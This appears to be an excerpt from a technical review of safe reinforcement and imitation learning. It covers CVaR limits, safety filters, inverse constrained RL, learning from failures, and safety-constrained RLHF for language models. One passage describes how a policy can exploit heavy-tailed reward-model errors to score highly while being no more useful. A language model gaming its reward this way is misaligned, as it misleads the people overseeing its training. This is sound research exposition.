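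When the guard was present 15% of the time, ORAC found the long path in all ten training runs and WCSAC in six. When the guard was present 10% of the time, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. A small bonus on the way to the long path helped both methods. The researchers had added it after early runs failed to explore that path.

The advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a navigation task with a limit of 10 on CVaR_0.75, ORAC had an average reward of 32.8 ± 2.4 and a CVaR of 10.0 ± 2.9, compared with 32.1 ± 1.3 and 10.6 ± 5.4 for WCSAC. In a harder task with moving obstacles, both methods exceeded the limit, with a CVaR of 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC. The method with a limit on the mean cost exceeded its limit in both tasks, with average costs of 15.5 and 19.7. Primal-dual training therefore does not ensure that a policy meets its limit.

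Tail limits can also reduce reward. In a simulation of a building with random power cuts, ORAC and WCSAC both kept CVaR_0.95 below the limit of 720, but their rewards were −1,299 and −1,418. The method that limited the mean had a reward of −606, but its CVaR_0.95 was 861.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the CVaR of safety violations to the objective with a fixed weight. The simulated robot reached its goal more often and collided less than risk-neutral versions. However, a fixed weight does not hold CVaR to any particular value.

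### Interleaving imitation and safety steps

In imitation learning, a developer can use the imitation loss as the objective and update the multiplier as usual. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) does this with demonstrations that already satisfy the constraints. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) allow unsafe demonstrations and do not combine imitation and safety into one objective.

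Their method requires a known set of safe actions for each state. An action is safe if it leads to a state from which the system can stay within its limits indefinitely. The projection of an unsafe action is the closest safe action, and a safe action is its own projection. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Take one gradient step that moves the policy's actions towards the expert's.
2. Find the projection of the policy's action in each training state.
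3. Take several gradient steps that move the policy's actions towards these projections. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

One version keeps the targets from step 2 fixed throughout step 3, while the other recalculates them before every safety step. Several safety steps are necessary because all states share the same network, so correcting the action in one state also changes the actions in others.

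Cao and Borrelli prove that a penalty on the squared distance from the safe set has a built-in bias. Suppose the expert's action is 2 and actions above 1 are unsafe. With a penalty weight of λ, the best compromise is 1 + 1/(1 + λ), which is unsafe for any finite λ. If imitation steps are interleaved with safety steps instead, an imitation step might move the action from 1 to 1.1. If each safety step halves the excess over 1, three steps bring the action down to 1.0125 and seven to about 1.0008.

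If the targets are recalculated, the policy's actions in the training states approach the safe set as the number of safety steps grows. The proof requires each safety step to move the actions in the right direction, with an error no larger than a fixed fraction (less than one) of the intended movement. If the targets are fixed, the network must also be able to reproduce them exactly.

A second result concerns how closely the policy imitates the expert. Let κ and κ_S be the relative errors of the imitation and safety steps, and d* the distance between the demonstrated actions and the safe set. If κ + κ_S is less than 1, the policy's eventual distance from the best safe actions is at most

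d* (κ + κ_S) / (1 − κ − κ_S)

With errors of 0.1 and 0.2, this is 0.43d*. Both results apply only to states in the training data, so a policy that drifts into other states has no guarantee there.

### The racing test

Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The expert was a planning algorithm, and the training data came from DAgger, so the expert labelled states that the policy had reached. A run counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 m from the centre line or turned more than 90° away from the track's direction. In the last row of the table, a safety filter corrected the expert's actions as it drove. The other rows show results without a filter during the test.

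| Method | Runs with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 |
| Behavioural cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Penalty, best weight (0.1) | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 149 of 720 (20.7%) | 5.209 |
| Lagrange multiplier, ending near 19 | 46 of 360 (12.8%) | 5.178 |
| Interleaving, fixed targets | 44 of 720 (6.1%) | 5.142 |
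| Interleaving, recalculated targets | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |
| Expert with a run-time filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 |

Interleaving with recalculated targets had about one-sixth as many violations as the best penalty, at nearly the same lap time. It used more computation, with up to eight safety steps for each imitation step. But the penalty method at weight 10 still had violations in 5.7% of runs when given the same number of safety calculations.

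Interleaving also has a weight, which scales its safety steps. At weights of 10 and 100, 1.2% of runs had a violation. At weights of 1 or less, 12.7% did, compared with 9.1% for the penalty over the same range. Cao and Borrelli conclude that the weight only has to be large enough, but a developer still needs a way to check that it is.

The researchers acknowledge that the theory does not explain the improvement. The filter changed the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps, and most of the resulting change in the network's output occurred in states that needed no correction. This violates the theorem's conditions. In a simpler control problem, a similar shortage of states needing correction made the method stall.

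The benefit came instead from the training data. A new policy trained by ordinary cloning on data collected during interleaved training had a violation in 3.6% of its runs, compared with 30.6% for one trained on data collected during ordinary cloning. The safety steps changed which states the policy visited, and the expert's answers in those states were safer to copy. A developer with only a fixed set of recordings might therefore see much less benefit.

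### Correcting actions at run time

A run-time safety filter leaves the policy alone and replaces an unsafe action just before the machine carries it out. One common type uses a control barrier function h(x), which is positive when the machine is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's that satisfies

dh/dt + κh ≥ 0

where κ is now a positive constant. With κ = 2 per second, a robot 1 m from an obstacle can approach at up to 2 m/s, but at 0.1 m it has to slow to 0.2 m/s. If the model and the measurements are right and the condition can always hold, the robot never reaches the obstacle.

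The filter can also push an imitator into states that are missing from its demonstrations. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot arm with an obstacle in its way. They used two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. Adding a filter prevented all collisions, but the arm completed the task in only 5% of runs with one model and 40% with the other.

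More varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance, even though their total number stayed the same. The filtered arm succeeded in 65% to 75% of runs when the training data included several routes to the goal, and in 75% to 90% when the data included different ways of avoiding obstacles. The filter was still necessary. Without it, the policies trained on these data avoided collisions on one task in only 80% and 65% of runs, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

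A filter can instead slow or stop the robot along its intended path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compared this braking with a control barrier function on a sorting task that a robot shared with a person. Braking succeeded in 80% of runs and the barrier function in 43%. The unfiltered policy completed 77% of runs but broke the safety rules in every one. Braking works well when the obstacle will move away, but it cannot steer the robot around one that stays put.

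Training with a filter can make a policy less dependent on it. In *SAFTER* (2026), a navigation policy trained this way succeeded in 95.1% of runs with the filter off and 99.7% with it on. Cao and Borrelli consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback for their method. In the racing test, the filtered expert was about 1.6% slower than the interleaved policy but had no violations.

### Wrong limits and violations during training

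A policy tends to take as much risk as its limit allows, because λ falls whenever the policy's risk is below the limit. In the bridge example, raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.04 accidents per trip doubles both the best policy's use of the bridge and its accident rate. A limit that is too strict can make the task impossible. If the maze's limit on expected cost were 3 instead of 5, neither path would meet it, so the learner could comply only by failing to reach the goal in some runs.

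The safety cost or safe set may also leave out a hazard. Huang and colleagues' filter keeps the robot's hand away from an obstacle, but its constraint does not cover the rest of the arm. Some developers try to infer missing constraints from demonstrations.

A policy may exceed even a correct limit during training. Primal-dual methods learn the right multiplier partly by exceeding the limit, and ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. In the racing test, nearly every run had a violation during the first 90 of 300 rounds of data collection, regardless of method. Wachi and colleagues note that methods designed for limits that apply at every step are more likely to offer guarantees during training. Learning from fixed recordings avoids the problem because the policy does not have to act before training ends.

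*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for learning under a limit on expected cost or on the probability of a violation. Each update stays as close as possible to the ordinary improvement step while keeping the estimated risk under control. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of runs per update.

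Reducing that margin can take many runs. For a limit on the probability of a violation, a sampling tolerance of one percentage point over 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence, requires at least 226,000 runs per update. The guarantee also permits some violations. With a 5% limit on their probability, 1,000 training runs could include about 50 violations even if every policy met the limit. Mestres and colleagues trained controllers in simulation and used them on a real humanoid robot and a drone without further training, though they acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

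## Inferring safety limits from demonstrations

A developer who cannot write down a safety limit may still have recordings of people who respect it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the task of inferring such unstated constraints from an expert's demonstrations. While inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward and assumes no constraints, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and infers the constraints.

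### What a detour reveals

Suppose the walls of a small grid leave only two routes from start to goal. The direct route takes five steps and passes through cells A, B, C and D, while the detour takes nine. An observer knows that each step carries a penalty of 1. If an expert always takes the detour, something on the direct route is probably forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. If F is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, the probability of a run that avoids F is

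P(τ | F) = exp(−βC(τ)) / Z(F)

and every other run has probability zero. Z(F) is the sum of exp(−βC(τ)) over all the runs that avoid F, and β sets how reliably the expert chooses low-cost runs. With β = 1 and nothing forbidden, the detour has a probability of only 0.018. Forbidding any cell on the direct route raises it to 1, so each recorded detour makes a constraint about 55 times more likely relative to no constraint. In general, the best explanation is the set F that rules out the most probable runs without ruling out any demonstration.

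The calculation cannot determine which of the four cells are forbidden, because all 15 possible combinations, from any single cell to all four, explain the detour equally well. More recordings of the same trip do not help, but a trip from another starting point might, since an expert who joins the direct route at C shows that C and D are permitted.

If any set of behaviours can be forbidden, the best fit to the demonstrations always comes from forbidding everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, starting with the one that rules out trajectories with the highest total probability, and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, this method found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an expert travelling from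 the bottom left corner to the bottom right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. A robot that relied on the inferred constraints could break this ban if it had a different destination. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the method matched the data closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

### Unknown rewards and imperfect experts

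If the observer does not know the reward, it may be possible to explain the detour without a constraint. Suppose the expert likes the view, so that each step of the detour has a penalty of 0.5. The detour's total penalty is then 4.5, less than the direct route's 5. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, but here constraints add further possible explanations.

One remedy is to learn the cost from demonstrations that the hazard does not affect. In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) call joint estimation of costs and constraints "difficult and often ambiguous". For each robotic arm task, they collect one set of demonstrations in which the unsafe region does not affect the best path and another in which it does. They learn the cost from the first set and the constraint from the second.

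Scobee and Sastry did something similar with people walking across a room. They learned a reward from walks through the empty space, then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free cells.

An imperfect expert weakens the inference in two ways. First, if β is 0.1 instead of 1, the expert takes the detour 40% of the time even when nothing is forbidden, so each detour multiplies the odds of a constraint by only 2.5. Ten detours would still be strong evidence if the expert's errors were independent. Second, the errors may not be independent. A driver who doesn't know the direct route will take the detour every time, and each new recording will increase confidence in a nonexistent constraint.

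The expert may also break a real constraint by accident. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, any demonstration that passes through A has zero probability if A is forbidden. One slip in a thousand runs therefore prevents the method from forbidding A.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Checking cells one at a time is impossible when states and actions are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 for permitted pairs and close to 0 for forbidden ones. For a whole run, ζ(τ) is the product of the outputs at every step. Written in costs, and leaving out a term that does not depend on ζ, the objective for N demonstrations is

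max over ζ of { (1/N) Σ_i log ζ(τ_i) − log Σ_τ exp(−βC(τ)) ζ(τ) }

The first term rewards the network for permitting the expert's runs. The second penalises it for permitting other runs, especially low-cost ones that the expert could have taken but did not. A further penalty on values of ζ(τ) below 1 encourages the network to forbid as little as possible. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to minimise the known cost while keeping its expected violations, as measured by 1 − ζ, under a very small limit. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.
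2. Sample runs from this policy, then adjust ζ to increase its output on the expert's pairs and reduce it on the policy's. Stop when the change in ζ is so large that the sampled runs no longer represent the policy it would produce.

On the small grid, the first policy takes the direct route, so step 2 lowers ζ on all of it. The next policy takes the detour, as the expert does, and the two adjustments cancel out. Nothing in the data distinguishes A from B, C and D. Neither does the extra penalty, because it applies to whole runs, and blocking one cell rules out the direct route as completely as blocking four.

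Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, but the hidden constraint forbade them from going more than a short distance backwards. The learned policies earned as much reward as the expert. A version of GAIL that added the known reward to its discriminator's score did equally well.

The difference appeared when Ant's constraints were transferred to two new robots, one a simple moving point and the other an Ant with two legs disabled. The new robots performed like experts only with the constraints from inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The GAIL version's discriminator learns what the expert did not do, which includes many harmless things. With its constraints, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, probably because too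 much was forbidden.

The method needs a simulator, its probability model is exact only in deterministic environments, and it covers only absolute prohibitions. It cannot infer how much risk the expert would accept when every route carries some risk of an accident.

### Copying safe behaviour without recovering the constraint

If the imitator will do the same task as the expert, it may not need to know the constraint. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* proposes SCOPIL, which maximises a known reward while limiting how far the policy's occupancy measure can differ from the expert's. In practice, it limits the behavioural cloning loss on the demonstrations.

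The test was a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole without crossing a line or entering a circle. From 40 demonstrated games, SCOPIL learned a policy that averaged 0.087 violations per game. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning averaged 1.54, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignored the constraints, averaged 1.99. SCOPIL's average reward was slightly lower, at −13.46, compared with −11.88 for inverse constrained reinforcement learning and −11.31 for SAC. The experts had passed the circle on one side in some games and on the other side in others, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning tended to average the two paths and roll the ball through the circle.

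Every test game started from a position in the demonstrations, which favours a method that copies them. In a harder version with nine constraints, SCOPIL had 1.71 violations per game, but no other method was tested. Its policy also contains no separate constraint that a developer could inspect or transfer to another robot.

Close copying has another drawback if the safe demonstrator is slow. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use two sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other fast but possibly unsafe. They regard recovering a cost function as ill-posed and solve a different problem:

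min over π of D_KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_fast), subject to ρ_π(s, a) = 0 wherever ρ_safe(s, a) = 0

The policy imitates the fast demonstrator but uses only state-action pairs that the safe demonstrator also uses, regardless of how often. The algorithm learns from fixed recordings, including a large unlabelled set. It trains a classifier to score how typical each pair is of the safe demonstrations, and sets the threshold so that about 1% of the safe pairs fall below it.

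Seo and colleagues tested this on 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations of each kind. DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 tasks and had the best return of any safe method on 19, counting ties. A version of an earlier method that also matched how often the safe demonstrator used each pair stayed within the limit on 32 tasks, but its average return was lower in all three groups of tasks (0.27 compared with 0.37 in the largest). On a real wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, taking 16.9 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the safe demonstrations took 36.0 seconds and succeeded in eight trials.

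The approach assumes that each pair is either safe or unsafe, however often the policy uses it. That assumption fails for outcome risk. Suppose a driver keeps to a limit of 0.02 accidents per trip by taking the bridge on 40% of trips, and a faster driver always takes it. Because the safe driver sometimes takes the bridge, the approach treats it as safe, so the imitator can take it every time, which raises the accident rate to 0.05. Seo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. This guarantee does not cover the policy they train, which gives some probability to every action.

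### Pessimism away from demonstrated states

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that inverse constrained reinforcement learning evaluates each run as a whole. If ζ is 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the product for the run is only 0.37. An agent that has made one doubtful move also gets little guidance on how to return to safety.

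Their algorithm, SafeQIL, works one step at a time. A discriminator φ(s) estimates the probability that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, and the agent learns from a mixture of the known task reward r and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

R = φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s)

If r is 1, the mixture is about 0.89 in a familiar state with φ = 0.9 and −1.09 in an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.2. An action that leads back to familiar states can still have a high value, because the task reward counts again once the agent reaches them.

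SafeQIL also limits the estimated value Q(s, a) of actions in unfamiliar states. It finds a similar demonstrated state and penalises any estimate above the value of the expert's action there. If that value is 12, SafeQIL penalises an estimate of 20 but not one of 9. An unfamiliar shortcut should therefore not get a higher estimate than the demonstrated route.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The agents had access to the task reward but not the safety cost. The table gives the average safety cost with standard deviation over three seeds, and the average reward in brackets. VICRL is a version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that estimates a distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL uses GAIL's discriminator as its only reward. The researchers ran inverse constrained reinforcement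 learning with two settings, and the table gives results for the setting with the lower cost.

| Method | Reach a goal | Move in a circle | Press buttons | Push a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 34.2 ± 2.7 (5.3) | 29.3 ± 8.4 (27.1) | 70.1 ± 73.0 (−3.8) | 57.2 ± 30.0 (−0.6) |
| Inverse constrained RL | 42.8 ± 35.4 (−0.5) | 34.1 ± 16.7 (8.2) | 145.9 ± 23.5 (−15.8) | 178.8 ± 60.7 (1.2) |
| VICRL | 63.0 ± 10.8 (21.9) | 5.5 ± 0.8 (26.3) | 34.7 ± 23.4 (−14.1) | 55.8 ± 71.5 (−9.1) |
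| SAC-GAIL | 44.8 ± 18.6 (7.2) | 34.0 ± 28.0 (11.9) | 98.2 ± 81.5 (0.1) | 88.0 ± 10.6 (0.8) |
| SAC, no constraints | 49.2 ± 2.2 (27.5) | 392.2 ± 4.4 (58.8) | 299.3 ± 20.6 (19.5) | 245.4 ± 28.5 (1.5) |
| Human | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, by 30% to 92% compared with unconstrained SAC, and avoided VICRL's very low rewards on the last two. But VICRL had a lower average cost on three of the four tasks, and SafeQIL's reward was negative on two. No method came close to the human demonstrators, who incurred no safety cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. The researchers tuned every method towards a good balance of reward and cost, which a developer could not do without observing the cost.

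The evidence that the limit on values helps is also weak. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the limit on the first task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, although the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14.0. They conclude that the limit makes results more consistent, but even that is uncertain with three seeds.

### Barrier functions learned from observation

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from the sequence of states alone, such as the positions of a car on its way to a goal. It does not need the known reward that SafeQIL requires or the expert's actions that most imitation methods require.

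Their idea is to make GAIL's discriminator double as a control barrier function h(s), which is positive in safe states, as in a run-time safety filter. The discriminator scores a move from s to s′ as

D(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + κh(s)

With κ = 0.5, a move from h = 1 to h = 0.6 scores 0.1, while a move from h = 1 to 0.3 scores −0.2 because it approaches the boundary too quickly. Training raises D on the expert's moves and lowers it on the imitator's. It also pushes h above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the imitator's. The imitator learns to make high-scoring moves.

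This method treats everything the expert does as safe and everything the imitator does as unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the imitator improves. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also rule out safe behaviour if the demonstrations show only a few of the possible strategies.

The barrier function was added to GAIL and to MPAIL, a related method that uses a model of the robot to plan its moves. The simulated tests included a wall where there had been none during training. The real-world tests used a small car and four obstacle layouts.

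| Method | Collisions in simulation | Reward in simulation | Real trials: reached goal | Real trials: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% ± 25.4 | −0.03 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0.30 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 0.46 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0.34 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The barrier function eliminated collisions for both methods but lowered MPAIL's reward in simulation. AIRL, another adversarial method, had no collisions in simulation even without a barrier. In the real trials, GAIL with a barrier almost never reached the goal, so its lack of collisions is weak evidence of safe driving. The planning version's result is more convincing, although 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

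The expert's recordings contained no obstacles, but the imitator faced randomly placed walls in simulation and learned from those encounters. It kept colliding during training, even with the barrier, so the method learned about danger partly from the imitator's own failures.

### Learning from bad examples

Recordings of failure often already exist. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues) mentions the data recorders in crashed cars and the toxic replies that chatbot users report. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran) adds that collecting risky runs can be feasible even when nobody can specify a safety cost for each step.

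One way to use such runs is to train a policy to differ from them as much as possible. Jang and colleagues point out that the KL divergence from the bad behaviour has no upper limit, so training can push it towards infinity and become unstable. *UNIQ* (2024) nevertheless aims to maximise the distance from an undesired policy, and uses unlabelled demonstrations to estimate its objective.

SafeDICE uses subtraction instead. It starts with a few runs labelled as bad and many unlabelled runs, some good and some bad. If m is the share of bad behaviour in the unlabelled data, the occupancy measure of the good behaviour is

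ρ_good = (ρ_unlabelled − m ρ_bad) / (1 − m)

The algorithm trains a policy to match ρ_good by cloning the unlabelled data, with more weight on the state-action pairs that good behaviour produces more often. The share m is unknown, so SafeDICE sets it to the smallest value of ρ_unlabelled/ρ_bad over all state-action pairs. This is the largest share of bad behaviour that the method can subtract without making any frequency negative.

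Suppose driving consists of three manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Bad runs | Unlabelled runs | Ratio | Inferred good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| Tailgating | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Running a red light | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

The smallest ratio is 0.25, so SafeDICE infers that a quarter of the unlabelled behaviour is bad. This is correct if good drivers never run red lights. If they do so at most ε times as often as bad drivers, the error in the inferred behaviour, measured by total variation distance, is at most ε/(1 + ε).

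In simulated control tasks, Jang and colleagues found that SafeDICE met the cost limit more reliably than four baselines without losing reward. SafeDICE models only two kinds of behaviour, preferred and non-preferred. *OSIL* (2026) also learns from labelled bad runs, but works with unlabelled runs whose costs vary.

Labels based on outcomes can lead SafeDICE to forbid too much. Suppose 60% of the unlabelled trips use the bridge, and all the labelled runs are bridge accidents. The smallest ratio is 0.6, so the method subtracts every bridge trip, although 95% of them end safely. This may suit a developer who wants to avoid accidents above all else, but the method ignores how likely an accident is, which both expected cost and CVaR take into account.

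Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, use failed runs to learn a reward. They focus on trap states, from which a robot cannot recover, such as when it has pushed an object off the table. The environment gives no penalty for entering one. Their method starts with successful demonstrations and collects failures as the agent practises. It labels the state at step t of a run of length T with a weight

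w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(kt) − 1)/(e^(kT) − 1))^t

where k controls how quickly the weight grows. The label is +w(t) if the run succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, and a neural network learns to predict these labels from the state. With T = 10 and k = 0.5, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 8 are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.97. Late states therefore matter most, and the labels of a state that appears equally late in successes and failures cancel out.

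The method's advantage was largest on tasks with traps. In a maze with hidden traps and random goals, its average return was 201, compared with 114 for GAIL, the best of six baselines. In the pushing task, its return was −35 and the best baseline's was −76. On two tasks without such obvious traps, reaching with an arm and driving a car up a hill, the best baseline did about equally well. The weighting assumes that a run goes wrong near its end, so if a wrong turn at step 2 makes a crash at step 10 unavoidable, the wrong turn gets almost no blame.

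Even so, a few failures can provide information that no number of safe runs can. On the small grid, a thousand detours cannot show which cell of the direct route is dangerous, but one run that passes through A and B and fails on entering C shows that C is, provided that the harm is immediate and not a matter of chance. It also shows that A and B are usable, which matters if a robot's own route crosses them. Using an accident file also avoids a great deal of recording, because ordinary bridge trips seldom include an accident. But the run that fails at C does not show whether D is safe, and an accident file without the number of safe trips does not show how often accidents happen.

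## Tail risk, added reward and safety limits in language-model training

Language-model developers also choose among copying good examples, adding a reward and setting a safety limit. Here the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a trajectory is a complete reply. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so for a given prompt all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

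Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning on text. The developer collects good replies and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. When the trained model writes a reply, each token it produces becomes part of its input, just as a cloned driver's actions determine the states it meets. The model also copies the proportions in its data, so if 1% of the example replies are harmful, a perfect clone gives harmful replies 1% of the time.

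### A learned reward and a penalty for moving away

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Under the usual assumption, when one reply scores 2 points higher than another, people prefer it about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

When the score is the only objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if many others are nearly as good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers therefore add the same KL penalty that some driving systems use after imitation. Here the reference policy π₀ is usually the fine-tuned clone.

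The best policy follows in a few lines, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows. For a fixed prompt and a reward r, the objective is a sum over replies y:

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a multiplier μ for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β( log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1 ) + μ = 0

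Solving for π(y), and collecting the terms that are the same for every reply into a constant Z, gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that reply 2 points below the others. The harmful share falls to 0.14% with β = 1 and to about 0.02% with β = 0.5, but never to zero. If the reward model instead mistakenly scores the harmful reply 2 points above the others, its share rises to 7% with β = 1 and 36% with β = 0.5. The penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward only if β is large enough, but a large β also preserves more of the reference policy's harmful replies.

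Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless reply once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising that reply's probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty can work, but they warn that future reward models may not.

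The penalty may also do less in practice than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same KL distance, an explicit penalty increases the learned reward but not the true one. Stopping training at a set KL distance often works about as well.

The reference policy only imitates people. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy close to an imitator need not be close to the person it imitates, because the imitator may give some probability to things the person would never do. They propose measuring the distance from a pessimistic imitator instead, one that asks for help when its candidate policies disagree. If this imitator is cautious enough, a policy close to it is also close to the person. They summarise this stricter rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". However, the imitator can be so cautious that no policy is close to it.

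### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

A single reward has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, since a refusal may be safe but useless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two and treats safety as a constraint. People ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each reply safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm.

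The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C, whose output is positive for replies it considers harmful and negative for the rest. Dai and colleagues originally wanted C to be at most zero for every reply. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

max over π of E[R], subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

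The developer chooses d, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

Safe replies have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If 90% of replies have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets the limit for any d up to 0.8. But a harmless reply to one user does not reduce the harm to another user who receives a harmful one.

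Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training data. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Ratings of helpfulness also rose, so the model did not become safer just by refusing everything. The percentages don't measure how bad the worst replies were. The new prompts and human labels also contributed, so the reduction was not due to the constraint alone.

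A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 tests the constraint better. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the replies. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier defines the same objective. The advantage may therefore have come from changing the weight during training, or from reaching a value that the researchers had not tried.

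Judging helpfulness and safety separately also made raters' judgements more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

Later work keeps the separate cost model but changes the limit or how to enforce it:

- HC-RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes, requires the limit to hold with high confidence.
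- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that process images as well as text.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes the largest change to how tail risk is handled. It uses first-order stochastic dominance to compare the new model's distribution of costs with the reference model's. If the new model meets this criterion, its CVaR is no higher than the reference model's at any level. This is a weak standard if the reference model has high tail costs, as it is in RS-GAIL when the expert does.

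### Risk-averse fine-tuning: training on the worst replies

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to RLHF directly. Their method, RA-RLHF, needs only one reward model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate a reply to each.
2. Score every reply with the reward model.
3. Keep the replies with the lowest scores.
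4. Update the policy on those replies alone, with the usual KL penalty.

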